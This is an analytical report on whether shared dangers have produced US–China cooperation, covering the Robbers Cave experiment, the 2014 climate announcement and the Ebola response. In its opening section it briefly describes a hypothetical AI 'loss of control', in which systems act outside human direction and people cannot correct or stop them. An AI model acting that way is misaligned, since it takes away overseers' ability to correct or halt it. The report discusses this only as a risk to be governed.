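# Whether Shared Catastrophic Threats Have Overcome US–China Rivalry: Climate, Pandemics and AI

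## The claim that a common danger can override rivalry

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies and military budgets, and each government treats the other as its chief rival. Both countries also face dangers that neither can remove alone: a warming climate, new epidemic diseases and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) that people might fail to control. Diplomats and scientists have long hoped that such dangers would lead the two governments to cooperate despite their rivalry. Several events since 2014 have tested that hope. In November 2014 the two presidents announced climate targets together. In 2014 and 2015 Americans and Chinese both fought Ebola in West Africa. In 2020 the two governments fell out over COVID-19, and since late 2023 they have talked on and off about AI.

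In this report, strategic competition means rivalry in which each state tries to gain a lasting military, economic or technological advantage over the other. A shared threat is a danger that would seriously harm both states and that neither can fully remove alone. The claim that a shared threat can override rivalry has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, fear of a shared catastrophe makes rivals set their competition aside. In the weak form, fear leads them to cooperate in a narrow area while they continue to compete elsewhere. For example, their laboratories might exchange virus samples while their navies shadow each other at sea.

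Most specialists on US–China relations have held something like the weak form. *Virus Competition Is Wrecking China-U.S. Cooperation Hopes*, a 2020 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that even the fiercest American hawks generally left room for joint work on climate change and nuclear non-proliferation. In *Can the United States and China Cooperate on the Coronavirus?*, Haenle and Tcheyan (2020) recall unofficial meetings where American and Chinese experts readily agreed that their governments should consult more on epidemics, even when relations were at their worst. They also cite the attacks of September 2001 and the global financial crisis as shocks that gave Washington and Beijing new reasons to work together. But a shared threat can also give rivals something new to compete over. *In War Against Coronavirus*, published in The National Interest, argues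 that neither state could defeat the pandemic without the other, yet how well each coped would affect its standing in the contest for leadership.

For AI, the common danger is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. Such systems would endanger Americans and Chinese alike, so people who make the claim expect the two governments to restrain dangerous AI together. The strong form of the claim is that the governments would give up part of the race for better systems, and the weak form is that they would keep racing but exchange warnings and safety methods.

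### A summer camp and an invasion from space

The best-known evidence that a common problem can reconcile enemies is the Robbers Cave experiment, which Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran in 1954 at a boys' camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. Sherif describes it in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*. The researchers picked healthy, well-adjusted boys of eleven and twelve (22 of them, according to Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*) who came from similar Protestant families and didn't know one another. Posing as camp staff, they kept the boys in two separate groups until each had its own leaders, habits and name, the Eagles and the Rattlers. Then they set the groups against each other in a tournament with attractive prizes for the winners only. The boys moved from name-calling to fights and raids on each other's cabins.

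The researchers next tried to undo the hostility, starting with simple contact. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) lists seven occasions on which the groups shared a pleasant activity, such as a meal, a film or a box of firecrackers on the Fourth of July. None of these helped, and at two of the meals the boys threw food at each other.

So the staff turned to what Sherif calls superordinate goals, which both groups badly want and neither can reach alone. They shut the valve on the camp's water tank, put two boulders over it, stuffed sacking into the faucet and let both groups grow thirsty. According to Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, boys from both groups worked together to clear the faucet, and the Rattlers, who had canteens, let the Eagles drink first. The next morning the two groups had another food fight. Later tasks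 required them to pool their resources for a film they wanted to see, and to get a vehicle working when everyone was hungry and the food was some distance away.

By the end, the share of friends chosen from the other group had risen from almost none to 23 per cent in one group, and had reached 36 per cent in the other. The share of ratings that judged the other group most harshly, such as "all of them are stinkers", fell from 21 to 1.5 per cent in one group and from 36.5 to 6 per cent in the other.

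Sherif's first hypothesis, that hostile groups would cooperate on a goal neither could reach alone, resembles the weak form of the claim about states. His second, that repeated cooperation would reduce the hostility itself, is closer to the strong form. The boys' behavior supported both, but the second effect took much longer. They cooperated at once when they were thirsty, but Sherif and colleagues report that the old group divisions and friction returned as soon as the first problems were solved. The hostility faded only after a series of joint tasks.

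This experiment supports only limited inferences about governments. The tournament had ended before the water stopped, so the boys had little left to win from each other, whereas China and the United States keep competing during every joint project. The researchers also didn't test a common enemy, the remedy people most often have in mind. It had worked in their 1949 experiment, but they rejected it in 1954 because uniting two groups against a third only widens the conflict. However, a virus or a warming climate is more like the blocked water tank than a common enemy.

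The Robbers Cave experiment itself may be unreliable. The writer Gina Perry went through its records and interviewed some of the boys decades later. According to the Australian Book Review's summary of her book, Sherif aborted and then suppressed a nearly identical study in 1953 when it failed to go to plan, and in 1954 his staff steered the boys towards the result he wanted. "Suppressed" may be a little strong, since Sherif lists the 1953 experiment in his paper, though he draws his conclusions from those of 1949 and 1954. Dublin Review of Books' *Them and Us* (2018) accepts that the results now look manipulated but points out that the theory could still be right. The experiment is best treated as weak evidence that a common problem brings rivals together, although it vividly illustrates how that might happen.

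The strong form of the claim owes much of its popular appeal to Ronald Reagan, who met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985. According to the American record of their first dinner (Reagan Library, 2026), Reagan said that news of aliens approaching on Halley's Comet would unite all the peoples of the world. Two weeks later he told pupils at a Maryland high school that he had also made the point to Gorbachev in private. If a threat came from another planet, he said, "We'd forget all the little local differences that we have between our countries" (Reagan Library, 1985). In Gorbachev's later account, repeated by Smithsonian Magazine, Reagan asked whether the Soviet Union would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States, Gorbachev replied that it certainly would, and Reagan promised the same.

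The rest of the summit fits the strong claim less well. Nuclear war already threatened to destroy both countries, yet the two men spent much of their time in Geneva arguing about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. Gorbachev wanted it stopped because he thought such a shield would be useful only to a side that had struck first. Reagan offered to share the research results but would not give up the programme. In the same speech about the aliens, he told the pupils that he could no more negotiate it away than barter with their future. Rivals can make real concessions to each other, and in December 1987, after two more years of hard bargaining, the two leaders signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. But the treaty addressed a danger that each side posed to the other.

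### Four grades of cooperation

Governments describe very different kinds of cooperation in similarly warm terms, so it helps to rank them by how much each requires a government to give up. Rivals facing a common danger are like two competing bakeries on a street of old timber houses, where a fire in one would probably burn down both.

In *parallel action*, each side does what it would have done anyway, and the two announce it together. For example, two rival bakers who have each already ordered new ovens to save fuel might hang a joint banner about fire safety.

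In *coordinated action*, rivals adjust to each other by sharing data, dividing tasks or timing their moves, and they give up little strategic advantage. For example, two competing bakers can telephone each other when they smell smoke and have their chimneys swept in the same week without either losing customers.

A *strategic concession* requires a greater sacrifice, because one side gives up an advantage over its rival for the sake of the common goal. The larger bakery has always lit its oven at two in the morning and left it unattended, which lets it sell bread an hour before the smaller one. Its owner gives up the practice because of the fire risk and loses the early trade.

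The highest level is *joint enforcement against third parties*. The two bakers tell the flour merchant that they will buy elsewhere if he keeps supplying a third baker who refuses to sweep his chimney. Each must now use his influence on the other's behalf, perhaps against a friend, and trust the other not to secretly sell flour to the third baker.

From the outside, parallel action is easy to mistake for cooperation. The test is *additionality*, the part of a promised action that would not have happened without the agreement. If two bakers agree to replace their ovens now, and both would have done so in five years anyway, the agreement has added only five years of greater safety. Nobody can observe what a government would have done without an agreement, so the best evidence is usually the plans it had adopted before the talks began. Even that evidence is open to dispute, because the government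 might have dropped those plans if no agreement held it to them.

### What was given up, and what happened in a crisis

*Insulation* is the degree to which cooperation on one issue survives a crisis on another. If one baker sues the other over the name of his shop but they still telephone each other about smoke, their cooperation is well insulated. *Linkage* means making cooperation on one issue conditional on concessions on another, as when the baker being sued refuses to sweep his chimney until the other drops the suit.

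Linkage can produce results. At Geneva, according to the published record, Reagan told Gorbachev about a time he had used it. In 1981 the Soviet Union wanted a long-term grain agreement, and a group of Pentecostal Christians who had asked to emigrate was living in the basement of the US embassy in Moscow. Reagan told the Soviet ambassador privately that the agreement would have a better chance in the United States if the Soviets did something for them. The group soon left for America, and the two governments concluded the grain agreement shortly afterward. But a government that can trade its cooperation for concessions can also withhold it, and work against a shared threat then becomes one more thing to bargain with.

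Two questions follow, and they apply to every case from the climate announcement to the AI talks:

1. What did each side give up that it would otherwise have kept?
2. What happened to the cooperation when another dispute flared?

If the strong claim is right, the record should contain strategic concessions that held when the two governments quarrelled over Taiwan or tariffs. The weak claim requires only that each side adjusted its conduct to the other's and that some working contacts outlasted at least some of the quarrels, even if neither side gave up anything of strategic value. A joint statement that repeats existing plans and lapses at the next dispute supports neither claim.

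Good relations can produce cooperation without fear of a shared danger, so an agreement reached in a calm year is weak evidence that a danger overrode rivalry. Similarly, a communication channel that has not been through a crisis is untested. A state may also refuse to give something up even though it fears the catastrophe. This can happen in what game theorists call an assurance game, where each side prefers joint restraint but will restrain itself only if it expects the other to do so.

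### The rivalry in 2014 and after

In 2014 relations between the United States and China were quarrelsome but still fairly open. The most dangerous dispute was over the South China Sea. China claims most of it, including reefs and waters also claimed by the Philippines, Vietnam and others. Chinese dredgers were piling sand on to reefs in the Spratly Islands to make artificial islands, several of which later had runways. In May a Chinese state company moved an oil rig into waters that Vietnam regards as its own, and Chinese and Vietnamese ships collided near it. The United States takes no position on who owns the islands, but it has a defence treaty with the Philippines, and its ships and aircraft patrol the area. In August a Chinese fighter flew so close to an American patrol aircraft that the Pentagon protested publicly.

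In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, including producers of steel, aluminium and solar panels, to steal commercial secrets. Beijing denied the charge and suspended a joint working group on cyber security. It could also point to the documents on American surveillance that Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had leaked the year before. The two countries had been arguing about trade for longer. In 2014 the United States bought over $340 billion more in goods from China than it sold there. American companies complained of Chinese subsidies and of pressure to hand over technology, while Chinese officials complained of American limits on high-technology exports.

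In 2014 Chinese warships took part for the first time in RIMPAC, the large naval exercise that the United States leads off Hawaii. In 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to that year's exercise.

Between those two summers, American policy changed direction. In December 2017 the first Trump administration published a National Security Strategy that described China as a challenger to American power and prosperity. It imposed tariffs in 2018 and restrictions on the telecommunications company Huawei in 2019. Haenle and Tcheyan noted in February 2020 that a first trade deal, reached the month before, had eased the tension, but the relief did not last. In *It's not a cold war*, the political scientist Robert Ross (2020) counted nearly four years of rising tension and shrinking cooperation by June 2020. He thought the security conflict might be inescapable because China's rise was changing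 the balance of power in East Asia.

The change went beyond tariffs. A commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2020) observed that by April 2020, US and Chinese officials had come to see nearly every problem in terms of their countries' security competition. Health and climate officials who might once have dealt with foreign colleagues on a purely technical basis now had to reckon with suspicion at home.

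Joe Biden's administration kept most of the tariffs. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, and Chinese forces fired missiles into the waters around it in response. That October the administration restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. In 2025, after Trump returned to office, American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent for a time. China raised its own to 125 per cent and restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons, before the two governments agreed on a one-year truce in the autumn. Any cooperation that began in 2014 therefore had much less rivalry to override than cooperation that began in 2020 or later, and a failure in the later years may reflect the greater rivalry as much as any weakness in the fear of a common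 danger.

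## How the 2014 climate announcement was made and what it promised, 2009–2016

Before 2014, climate change was another source of conflict between Washington and Beijing, which disagreed over who had to act. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 sorted countries into developed and developing, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits only for the developed ones. Todd Stern, the chief American climate negotiator from 2009 to 2016, calls this division a "firewall" in the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast's *Todd Stern* (2019). The division had no end date, so China faced no binding limit even after it became the world's largest emitter, which it had done by 2007. The US Senate had resolved in advance to oppose such a treaty, and George W. Bush pulled out of the Kyoto process in 2001. Chinese officials replied that the West had been burning fossil fuels for two centuries and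 that the average American still emitted far more than the average Chinese.

### From Copenhagen to Sunnylands

The two positions clashed in December 2009 in Copenhagen, where many governments had hoped for a new treaty. By Stern's account, a draft by the Danish hosts leaked in the first days, and developing countries then mostly stayed away from the small meetings the Danes tried to arrange. On the last day President Obama wanted another talk with the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, but his staff had trouble finding Wen until someone heard he was in a room elsewhere in the conference centre. Obama walked in unannounced and found him with the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa.

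In the next hour or so they settled two points on which China had refused to compromise. Other countries could examine China's reports on its own emissions, under the mild name of "international consultations and analysis", and each country would submit its pledge to the UN climate body instead of only issuing a press release. The full conference then declined to adopt the accord and only took note of it.

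The pledges were modest. The United States offered to cut emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020. China offered to cut its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide (CO2) emitted per unit of economic output, by 40 to 45 per cent over the same period. Levi, in *What the Big U.S.-China Climate Announcement Means*, recalls that he and many other analysts thought China was offering only what they already expected to happen.

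Over the next five years both governments developed their own reasons to burn less coal. China's most pressing reason was air pollution. Goodell, in *How a deal was sealed*, cites an estimate that it contributed to 1.2 million premature deaths in China in 2010. A Greenpeace campaigner in Beijing told him that nobody in China denied climate change, but that people had more immediate problems, most of which came from coal. The American ambassador, Max Baucus, thought the Chinese government would face a "social revolt" if it didn't deal with them. In September 2013 the government announced a plan to bring coal below 65 per cent of the country's energy by 2017, and two months later the Communist Party's leaders promised new taxes on heavily polluting industries.

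Clean energy was also getting cheaper. In 2010 solar power in China cost about two and a half times as much as coal power, according to Zhang, Karplus and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon emissions in China*. If the government met its cost targets, solar would cost twice as much as coal by 2015 and one and a half times as much by 2020.

Obama had lost a climate bill in the Senate in 2010. After his re-election he turned to powers he could use without Congress, and in 2013 ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write limits on carbon from power plants.

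The first real agreement between the two countries concerned a much smaller matter, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) used as gases in air conditioners. Manufacturers had adopted HFCs because they don't damage the ozone layer, and people realised only later that they trap a great deal of heat. In June 2013, at the Sunnylands estate in California, Obama and China's new president, Xi Jinping, agreed to work together on phasing them down under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. That treaty had no firewall. It gave developing countries much the same duties as rich ones, starting about ten years later. This suited both China, which wanted more time, and the United States, which wanted every country to have duties.

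Stern had first met his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, four years earlier, when Xie came to Washington in March 2009. The Carnegie Endowment (2009), where Xie gave a speech that week, noted that more than a year of unofficial talks had preceded the visit. Stern told Xie that climate change might become a "positive pillar" in a difficult relationship. Xie neither agreed nor disagreed. Over the following years, each took the other to his home town, and Stern took Xie to a Chicago Cubs game. In NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)*, Stern guesses that they met more than a hundred times.

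### Nine months of private talks

In January 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry asked Stern what the two countries should do next. Someone on Stern's team proposed that they jointly announce their targets for the 2015 Paris climate conference when Obama visited Beijing in November. Stern liked the idea, but because China led the developing countries in the climate talks, he wasn't sure it would want to "walk down the aisle" with the United States.

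He and Kerry raised it in Beijing in February. The Chinese were interested but in no hurry, according to John Podesta, the White House counsellor who worked with Stern on the deal, so in March Obama wrote to Xi. In June the EPA published its proposed rule for existing power plants, the Clean Power Plan, which the American negotiators could cite as proof that they were serious. In July the Chinese told them a deal might be possible, but not until 2015. Obama wrote again in September. Later that month the vice-premier, Zhang Gaoli, told him in New York that Xi had decided to go ahead and wanted to make the announcement in Beijing around the time of the November summit of Pacific leaders.

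The Chinese did not present their numbers until the last week of October. The Americans wanted China's emissions to peak before 2030, but the Chinese replied that the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership, had already approved 2030. The Chinese had also mentioned an internal goal of getting 20 per cent of their energy from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030. Podesta and Stern pressed them to publish it, because a distant peak alone would look like permission to pollute for sixteen years. There was still no deal when Obama flew to Beijing. The day before the summit, the Chinese agreed to publish the goal and to say that they would try to peak early. In return, they secured wording that kept a distinction between the duties of developed and developing countries.

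Most of this account comes from Stern and Podesta, who had reason to present the deal as hard won. Xie, by contrast, told the Chinese magazine Caixin that each country had devised its targets independently and that they were not open to negotiation, according to *Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change* (2015), a digest of Chinese commentary. The two accounts are compatible because each government settled its main number at home, while the two sides negotiated which numbers to publish, when, and in what words.

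Each side did have a veto. Stern says it was always understood that neither president would appear with the other to announce targets if he thought the other's was too weak. That may have pushed both governments to aim higher while they were still working out their targets. But the only attempt to change a headline target that either side has described is the American request for China's emissions to peak earlier, which failed.

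### The text of 12 November 2014

Few people outside the two governments knew of the talks, and the announcement astonished the press. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the United States said it "intends to achieve" a cut in its emissions of 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and would make best efforts to reach 28 per cent. China said it "intends to achieve the peaking of CO2 emissions around 2030" and would make best efforts to peak earlier. It also said it intended to raise the non-fossil share of its energy to around 20 per cent by 2030.

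Both promises left some leeway. The American one covered all greenhouse gases but counted net emissions, after subtracting the carbon that forests and soils absorb. The Chinese one covered only CO2 and set no level for the peak, so China could have kept it by peaking at ten billion tonnes a year or at fifteen. Xie defended the word "around" as a sign that his government was serious and would not promise what it could not deliver.

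Neither promise was binding. Manning (2014), in *US-China Climate Deal*, called the result "less an agreement than two parallel pledges" and pointed out that it had no benchmarks for measuring progress and no penalties. In the rest of the announcement, the two governments said they would extend a shared research centre on clean energy, pay equally for a carbon storage project in China and keep working together on HFCs.

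The White House presented the American target as a doubling of effort, and the arithmetic supports this. If US emissions in 2005 are set at 100, the existing goal of a 17 per cent cut by 2020 would bring them to 83, a fall of about 1.2 per cent a year. The new target of a 26 to 28 per cent cut by 2025 would bring them to between 74 and 72, which requires a fall of 2.3 to 2.8 per cent a year after 2020. The White House's *FACT SHEET* gives the same rates. They assume that the country meets its 2020 goal, and any shortfall would require faster cuts over the following five years.

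### Would China's emissions have peaked anyway?

Additionality is hardest to judge for the Chinese peak, because some of the researchers who had been projecting China's emissions for years expected a peak at about the promised date. Berkeley Lab (2011) argued that Chinese demand for energy would level off on its own, because a country needs only so many refrigerators, roads and apartment blocks, and needs much less steel and cement once it has built them. Zhang and colleagues, a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), modelled the whole Chinese economy under three sets of policies. They published in 2016, but according to MIT CS3's *Paving the Way for Policy*, the study first came out in October 2014 and the team presented it to nearly 100 policymakers over a year.

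| Study and scenario | What it assumes | When CO2 stops rising | Level, billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, continued improvement | Moderate gains in efficiency | By 2033 | 12 |
| Berkeley Lab, accelerated improvement | Very aggressive gains in efficiency | 2027 | 9.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, no policy | No climate or energy policies after 2010 | Not before 2050 | 21 in 2050 |
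| Zhang and colleagues, continued effort | Carbon intensity keeps falling by about 3 per cent a year | 2035–2045 | 12 |
| Zhang and colleagues, accelerated effort | Policies announced in late 2013 and early 2014 | Around 2030 | 10 |

Even the more cautious Berkeley scenario assumes a good deal of government action, so critics of the deal went too far when they took the Berkeley projections to mean that China had promised nothing. Levi thought that China would have to depart significantly from the path most analysts expected. The World Resources Institute, in *The China-U.S. Climate Agreement*, likewise judged the promised peak an improvement on the current trajectory, in which it expected emissions reaching 12 to 14 billion tonnes and levelling off between 2030 and 2040. Xie said that Chinese institutes had estimated that emissions would peak between 2025 and 2035, or in 2040 without special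 government measures, and that the leadership had based its date on these studies.

How much the pledge added depends on which Chinese policies it is compared with. Compared with China's older policies, a peak in 2030 comes five to fifteen years sooner, and in the Tsinghua–MIT model it removes about 1.6 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2030 alone. But the policies that produce this result in the model are the ones China announced in late 2013 and early 2014. The coal plan and the party's economic reforms came before Kerry and Stern first raised a joint announcement in Beijing. Compared with the plans that existed before the talks, the promised peak added little or nothing. The White House came close to saying so in its fact sheet, where it expected China to peak before 2030 because of China's own economic reforms and measures against air pollution.

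Most of the emissions cuts in the model come from a carbon price that rises to $38 a tonne by 2030, but in 2014 China had no national carbon price, only some local trials. It had announced a direction and still had to pass most of the measures. Levi suggests that Xi may have wanted an international promise to strengthen his position against opponents at home. If so, the announcement made China more likely to carry out its plans, though nobody can measure by how much.

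The 20 per cent goal is a simpler case, because China had already adopted it in private. The White House estimated that it would require 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity, more than the capacity of all China's coal-fired power stations at the time. But China had reached 9.8 per cent by the end of 2013 and was already aiming for 15 per cent by 2020. Damien Ma of the Paulson Institute, quoted by Duck of Minerva (2014), thought the new figure "likely already baked in". The Americans got China to make the goal public, which made it harder to drop quietly.

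### The American target and its opponents

The American target was not very new either. The journalist Hope (2014) compared it with the goals Obama had already set, which began with a 17 per cent cut by 2020 and rose to 42 per cent in 2030 and 83 per cent in 2050. A straight line from the 2020 goal to the 2050 goal passes through exactly 28 per cent in 2025, the top of the range he announced in Beijing.

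The White House said that the United States could reach its target under existing law. Most of the measures it listed were rules already under way, including the Clean Power Plan, fuel standards for lorries and efficiency standards for appliances.

Existing plans, however, would not have been enough to meet the 2025 target. World Resources Institute said that the United States was not on course even for its 2020 goal unless it fully implemented the new rules, and that it would need further measures for 2025. Levi calculated that if the whole cut had to come from energy, power stations would have to burn about 75 per cent less coal by 2025. He concluded that the plan must rely heavily on cuts in other gases and on forests, and that Obama's successor would determine whether the country met the target. Nothing suggests that Obama chose the target because of what China offered. He needed one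 for Paris in any case and was due to submit it within five months.

Conservatives complained that America would cut emissions at once while China did nothing until 2030. The columnist Charles Krauthammer thought no deal had been so one-sided since the sale of Manhattan for $24 in 1626. Republicans had won control of the Senate eight days before the announcement, and Mitch McConnell, the incoming majority leader, called it an "unrealistic plan", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014). He had already promised to attack the EPA's power-plant rules, without which the United States could not meet its target.

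The complaint about China was weak because, as Senator Sheldon Whitehouse remarked, a country can't build a thousand gigawatts of clean power in the last week of 2029. China had to start at once. The threat to the American pledge was more serious. Obama relied on executive powers because Congress would not act, and a later president could reverse whatever he did with them. David Victor, a political scientist, told Goodell that it was not yet clear whether this was "an Obama climate agreement or a US climate agreement". Some supporters hoped that the Chinese pledge would protect the American one. Naomi Klein, whom Hope quotes, argued that any successor would now have to weigh the consequences of offending America's most important trading partner.

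In the event the next administration abandoned both the power-plant rule and the Paris Agreement, while China later tightened "around 2030" to "before 2030".

### Paris, joint ratification and Kigali

The two presidents said they were publishing their targets early to prompt other countries to act. Copenhagen had shown that the two largest emitters could block a treaty, and each had long used the other's inaction as an excuse for its own, as had other countries. Jairam Ramesh, a veteran Indian negotiator, said that Obama and Xi had broken "the logjam of climate politics". The Center for American Progress, a think tank Podesta had founded, claimed that China's early pledge put pressure on other developing countries to produce their own plans.

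The announcement's effect on what followed is uncertain. Governments had already agreed in 2013 to submit targets before the Paris conference, and the European Union had settled its own in October 2014, three weeks before the Beijing summit. More than 180 countries had submitted plans by the time the conference opened, and many would surely have done so without the announcement. The influence of its wording is easier to trace. The Beijing text said that countries' duties should differ "in light of different national circumstances". This phrase let China keep the principle of differentiated duties, which Chinese experts valued more than the numerical targets, and let the United States avoid dividing countries into two fixed lists. The Paris Agreement uses almost the same words and has the same basic design, in which each country picks its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

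In a joint statement with the United States in September 2015, China said that it would start a national carbon market in 2017 and set aside 20 billion yuan to help poorer countries with climate change, and Obama reaffirmed a promise of $3 billion for a UN climate fund. Stern recalls in NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (I)* that on the first day of the Paris conference, Xi told Obama that climate change had become a "bright spot" in the relationship. The two sides still bargained until two days before the conference ended. In March 2016 the presidents announced that both countries would sign the Paris agreement in April and join it as early as possible that year.

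Barack Obama and Xi Jinping formally joined the Paris Agreement together on 3 September 2016, when both were in Hangzhou for a summit. The agreement could take effect only when at least 55 countries with at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions had joined, and China and the United States accounted for about 38 per cent. Others followed within weeks, and the agreement came into force on 4 November, four days before Donald Trump won the presidential election. No member could give notice of leaving for three years after that. Obama had joined without a Senate vote, so the early date was one of the few protections for American membership.

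In Hangzhou the two sides also committed to finishing the work on HFCs that year, according to the White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016). In October nearly 200 countries met in Kigali, Rwanda, and amended the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries had to begin cutting HFCs in 2019. China and most other developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024 and start cutting in 2029.

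The Kigali Amendment is arguably the most substantial result of the partnership. Unlike the 2014 targets, it is binding, and it will eventually ban trade in HFCs with countries that don't join. It also put a burden on China, because Chinese factories made more HFCs than any other country's and American chemical companies held important patents on the substitutes. But China got the prospect of financial help and was allowed to start cutting later than the United States.

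### What neither side gave up

In 2014 the two governments chose targets that spared them the strategic risk of deep emissions cuts. Burning less coal usually meant making less steel, and a government that slowed its own growth while its rival kept growing would have lost ground that it might never recover. China kept the right to increase its emissions for sixteen years. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of its newer policies at only 2.6 per cent of consumption by 2050, before counting the benefits of cleaner air. The United States chose a target that it thought it could reach cheaply and without new laws.

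Both sides gave up positions in the climate talks. China stopped insisting that only rich countries should announce limits on their emissions, at some risk to its standing among developing countries, and the United States accepted language on differentiated responsibilities that it had resisted for years. Neither gave up any military, technological or commercial advantage over the other. They kept competing even over the equipment their targets required. In December 2014, a month after the Beijing announcement, the US Commerce Department set steep new duties on Chinese solar panels.

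The headline targets were therefore close to parallel action, since they were two existing plans announced together. The diplomacy around them was coordinated action. China made its announcement earlier than it had first proposed and published a goal it had meant to keep private, and the two governments timed their entry into the Paris Agreement together and worked jointly towards Kigali. None of this amounted to a strategic concession, and the two governments did not agree to jointly pressure countries that refused to act. The trade ban in the Kigali amendment is part of a treaty among nearly 200 countries, not a bilateral agreement.

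Climate cooperation survived the other disputes of those years. Hacking charges in May 2014 halted the talks on cyber security but not the climate talks. In October 2015 an American destroyer sailed close to one of China's artificial islands, but Xi and Obama still met amicably in Paris a month later. In July 2016 an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, a ruling the United States supported, and seven weeks later the two countries joined the Paris Agreement together. These disputes were serious, but both presidents wanted the climate work to continue, and neither tried to make it conditional on anything else.

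## Ebola in West Africa and the health ties behind the response, 2003–2016

On 12 November 2014, the day they announced their climate targets in Beijing, Obama and Xi also said their countries would work together against Ebola in West Africa. The Ebola virus passes between people through blood and other bodily fluids and kills around half of those it infects. The epidemic began in Guinea at the end of 2013 and spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. By mid-2016 more than 28,600 people had caught the disease and more than 11,300 had died.

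American officials who took part have since cited the response as proof that rivals can cooperate against a common danger. In one respect it tests that idea better than the climate targets do, because people from both countries had to do practical work in the same places within weeks. Some could do so because their agencies had already worked together for a decade.

### What SARS started

SARS, a severe pneumonia, emerged in southern China in late 2002. Chinese officials concealed its extent for months, and by the time it died out in 2003 it had reached more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800 people. The Chinese government sacked its health minister and the mayor of Beijing and began to spend heavily on disease control. American health officials also cared about Chinese laboratories, because the next pandemic could well start in China, where hundreds of millions of people lived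 close to pigs and poultry that can pass new strains of influenza to humans.

Flu specialists from the two countries had been in touch since 1978, and in 1989 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (US CDC) began funding some of China's flu monitoring. *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration* (Shu, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes how the work grew after SARS. In 2004 the US CDC signed an agreement with the Chinese National Influenza Center, which is part of China's disease agency (China CDC). In 2007 the two CDCs signed a wider agreement on new infectious diseases. That September the Americans posted their first flu specialist to China, as part of the US CDC's presence in Beijing. Washington cut that presence sharply after 2017.

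China's flu network grew from 8 laboratories in 2000 to 408 in 2014. China paid for most of the expansion, including the equivalent of $46 million in 2009, while the Americans mainly supplied training and methods. Fifteen of the Chinese centre's staff spent between one and 18 months in Atlanta, where the US CDC is based. With American support, the centre then gave lectures to 2,320 people from laboratories and hospitals around China and practical training to 450 laboratory specialists.

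The US CDC also helped run a Chinese training programme for field epidemiologists, who go to the site of an outbreak and trace how it is spreading. Twenty-four of the programme's graduates were among the Chinese experts who later went to West Africa, according to Aboaf's case study for the Carter Center, *U.S.-China Collaboration in Combating the 2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa*.

Both countries benefited from these ties when new viruses appeared. During the H1N1 swine flu pandemic of 2009, which began in North America, the heads and experts of the two CDCs held regular conference calls. The Americans sent the virus's genetic sequence to the Chinese centre, which used it to make test kits for laboratories across China. In 2013 the Chinese identified human infections with H7N9, a bird flu, and told the World Health Organization (WHO) on 31 March, within a week of receiving the first sample.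 They then shared the virus with laboratories abroad. Two US CDC epidemiologists travelled to China to help analyse the cases, and two Chinese scientists spent three months in Atlanta learning a faster way to sequence the virus.

This was coordinated action, and it lasted through a decade of disputes over trade, Taiwan and hacking. It probably also helped China report H7N9 far more quickly than SARS, though China's own spending and the memory of 2003 may explain most of the improvement. Shu and several co-authors worked for the two agencies, so they had reason to judge the partnership kindly. They admit that it never coordinated well with the Chinese authorities responsible for animal health, a serious gap because the viruses come from animals.

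### From the first cases to the Security Council

Guinea confirmed its Ebola outbreak in March 2014. In April China promised protective suits, disinfectant and other supplies worth 1 million yuan (about $160,000). Wang (2018), in *China’s Aid to Africa’s Fight Against Ebola*, calls them the first foreign supplies to reach the region. The disease seemed to be under control in May but came back in June. The US CDC began its main response in July.

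On 8 August the WHO declared an international emergency. Within four days, Chinese charter planes had delivered more than 80 tonnes of supplies, worth 30 million yuan, to the capitals of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. China sent three experts to each country to teach health workers to use the equipment. One of the experts, the virologist Liu, recalls in *On the ground in Western Africa* (2016) that China had never before sent public health specialists outside Asia to help control a disease.

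By September the number of cases was doubling every three weeks. Obama telephoned heads of state to ask each for specific help, such as health workers or mobile laboratories. Smith, who ran the American response at the National Security Council, writes in *How Foes Can Defeat a Common Enemy* that the instruction to approach Beijing came from the people fighting Ebola, who needed more laboratories and thought China could supply them, rather than from officials looking for ways to improve relations with China. In early September Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, was in Beijing to prepare for his November visit, and she asked for more Chinese help. (Aboaf dates the trip to August.) On 12 September China announced a third round of aid, worth 200 million yuan. On 16 September Obama said he would send 3,000 troops, and a Chinese laboratory team of 59 left for Sierra Leone.

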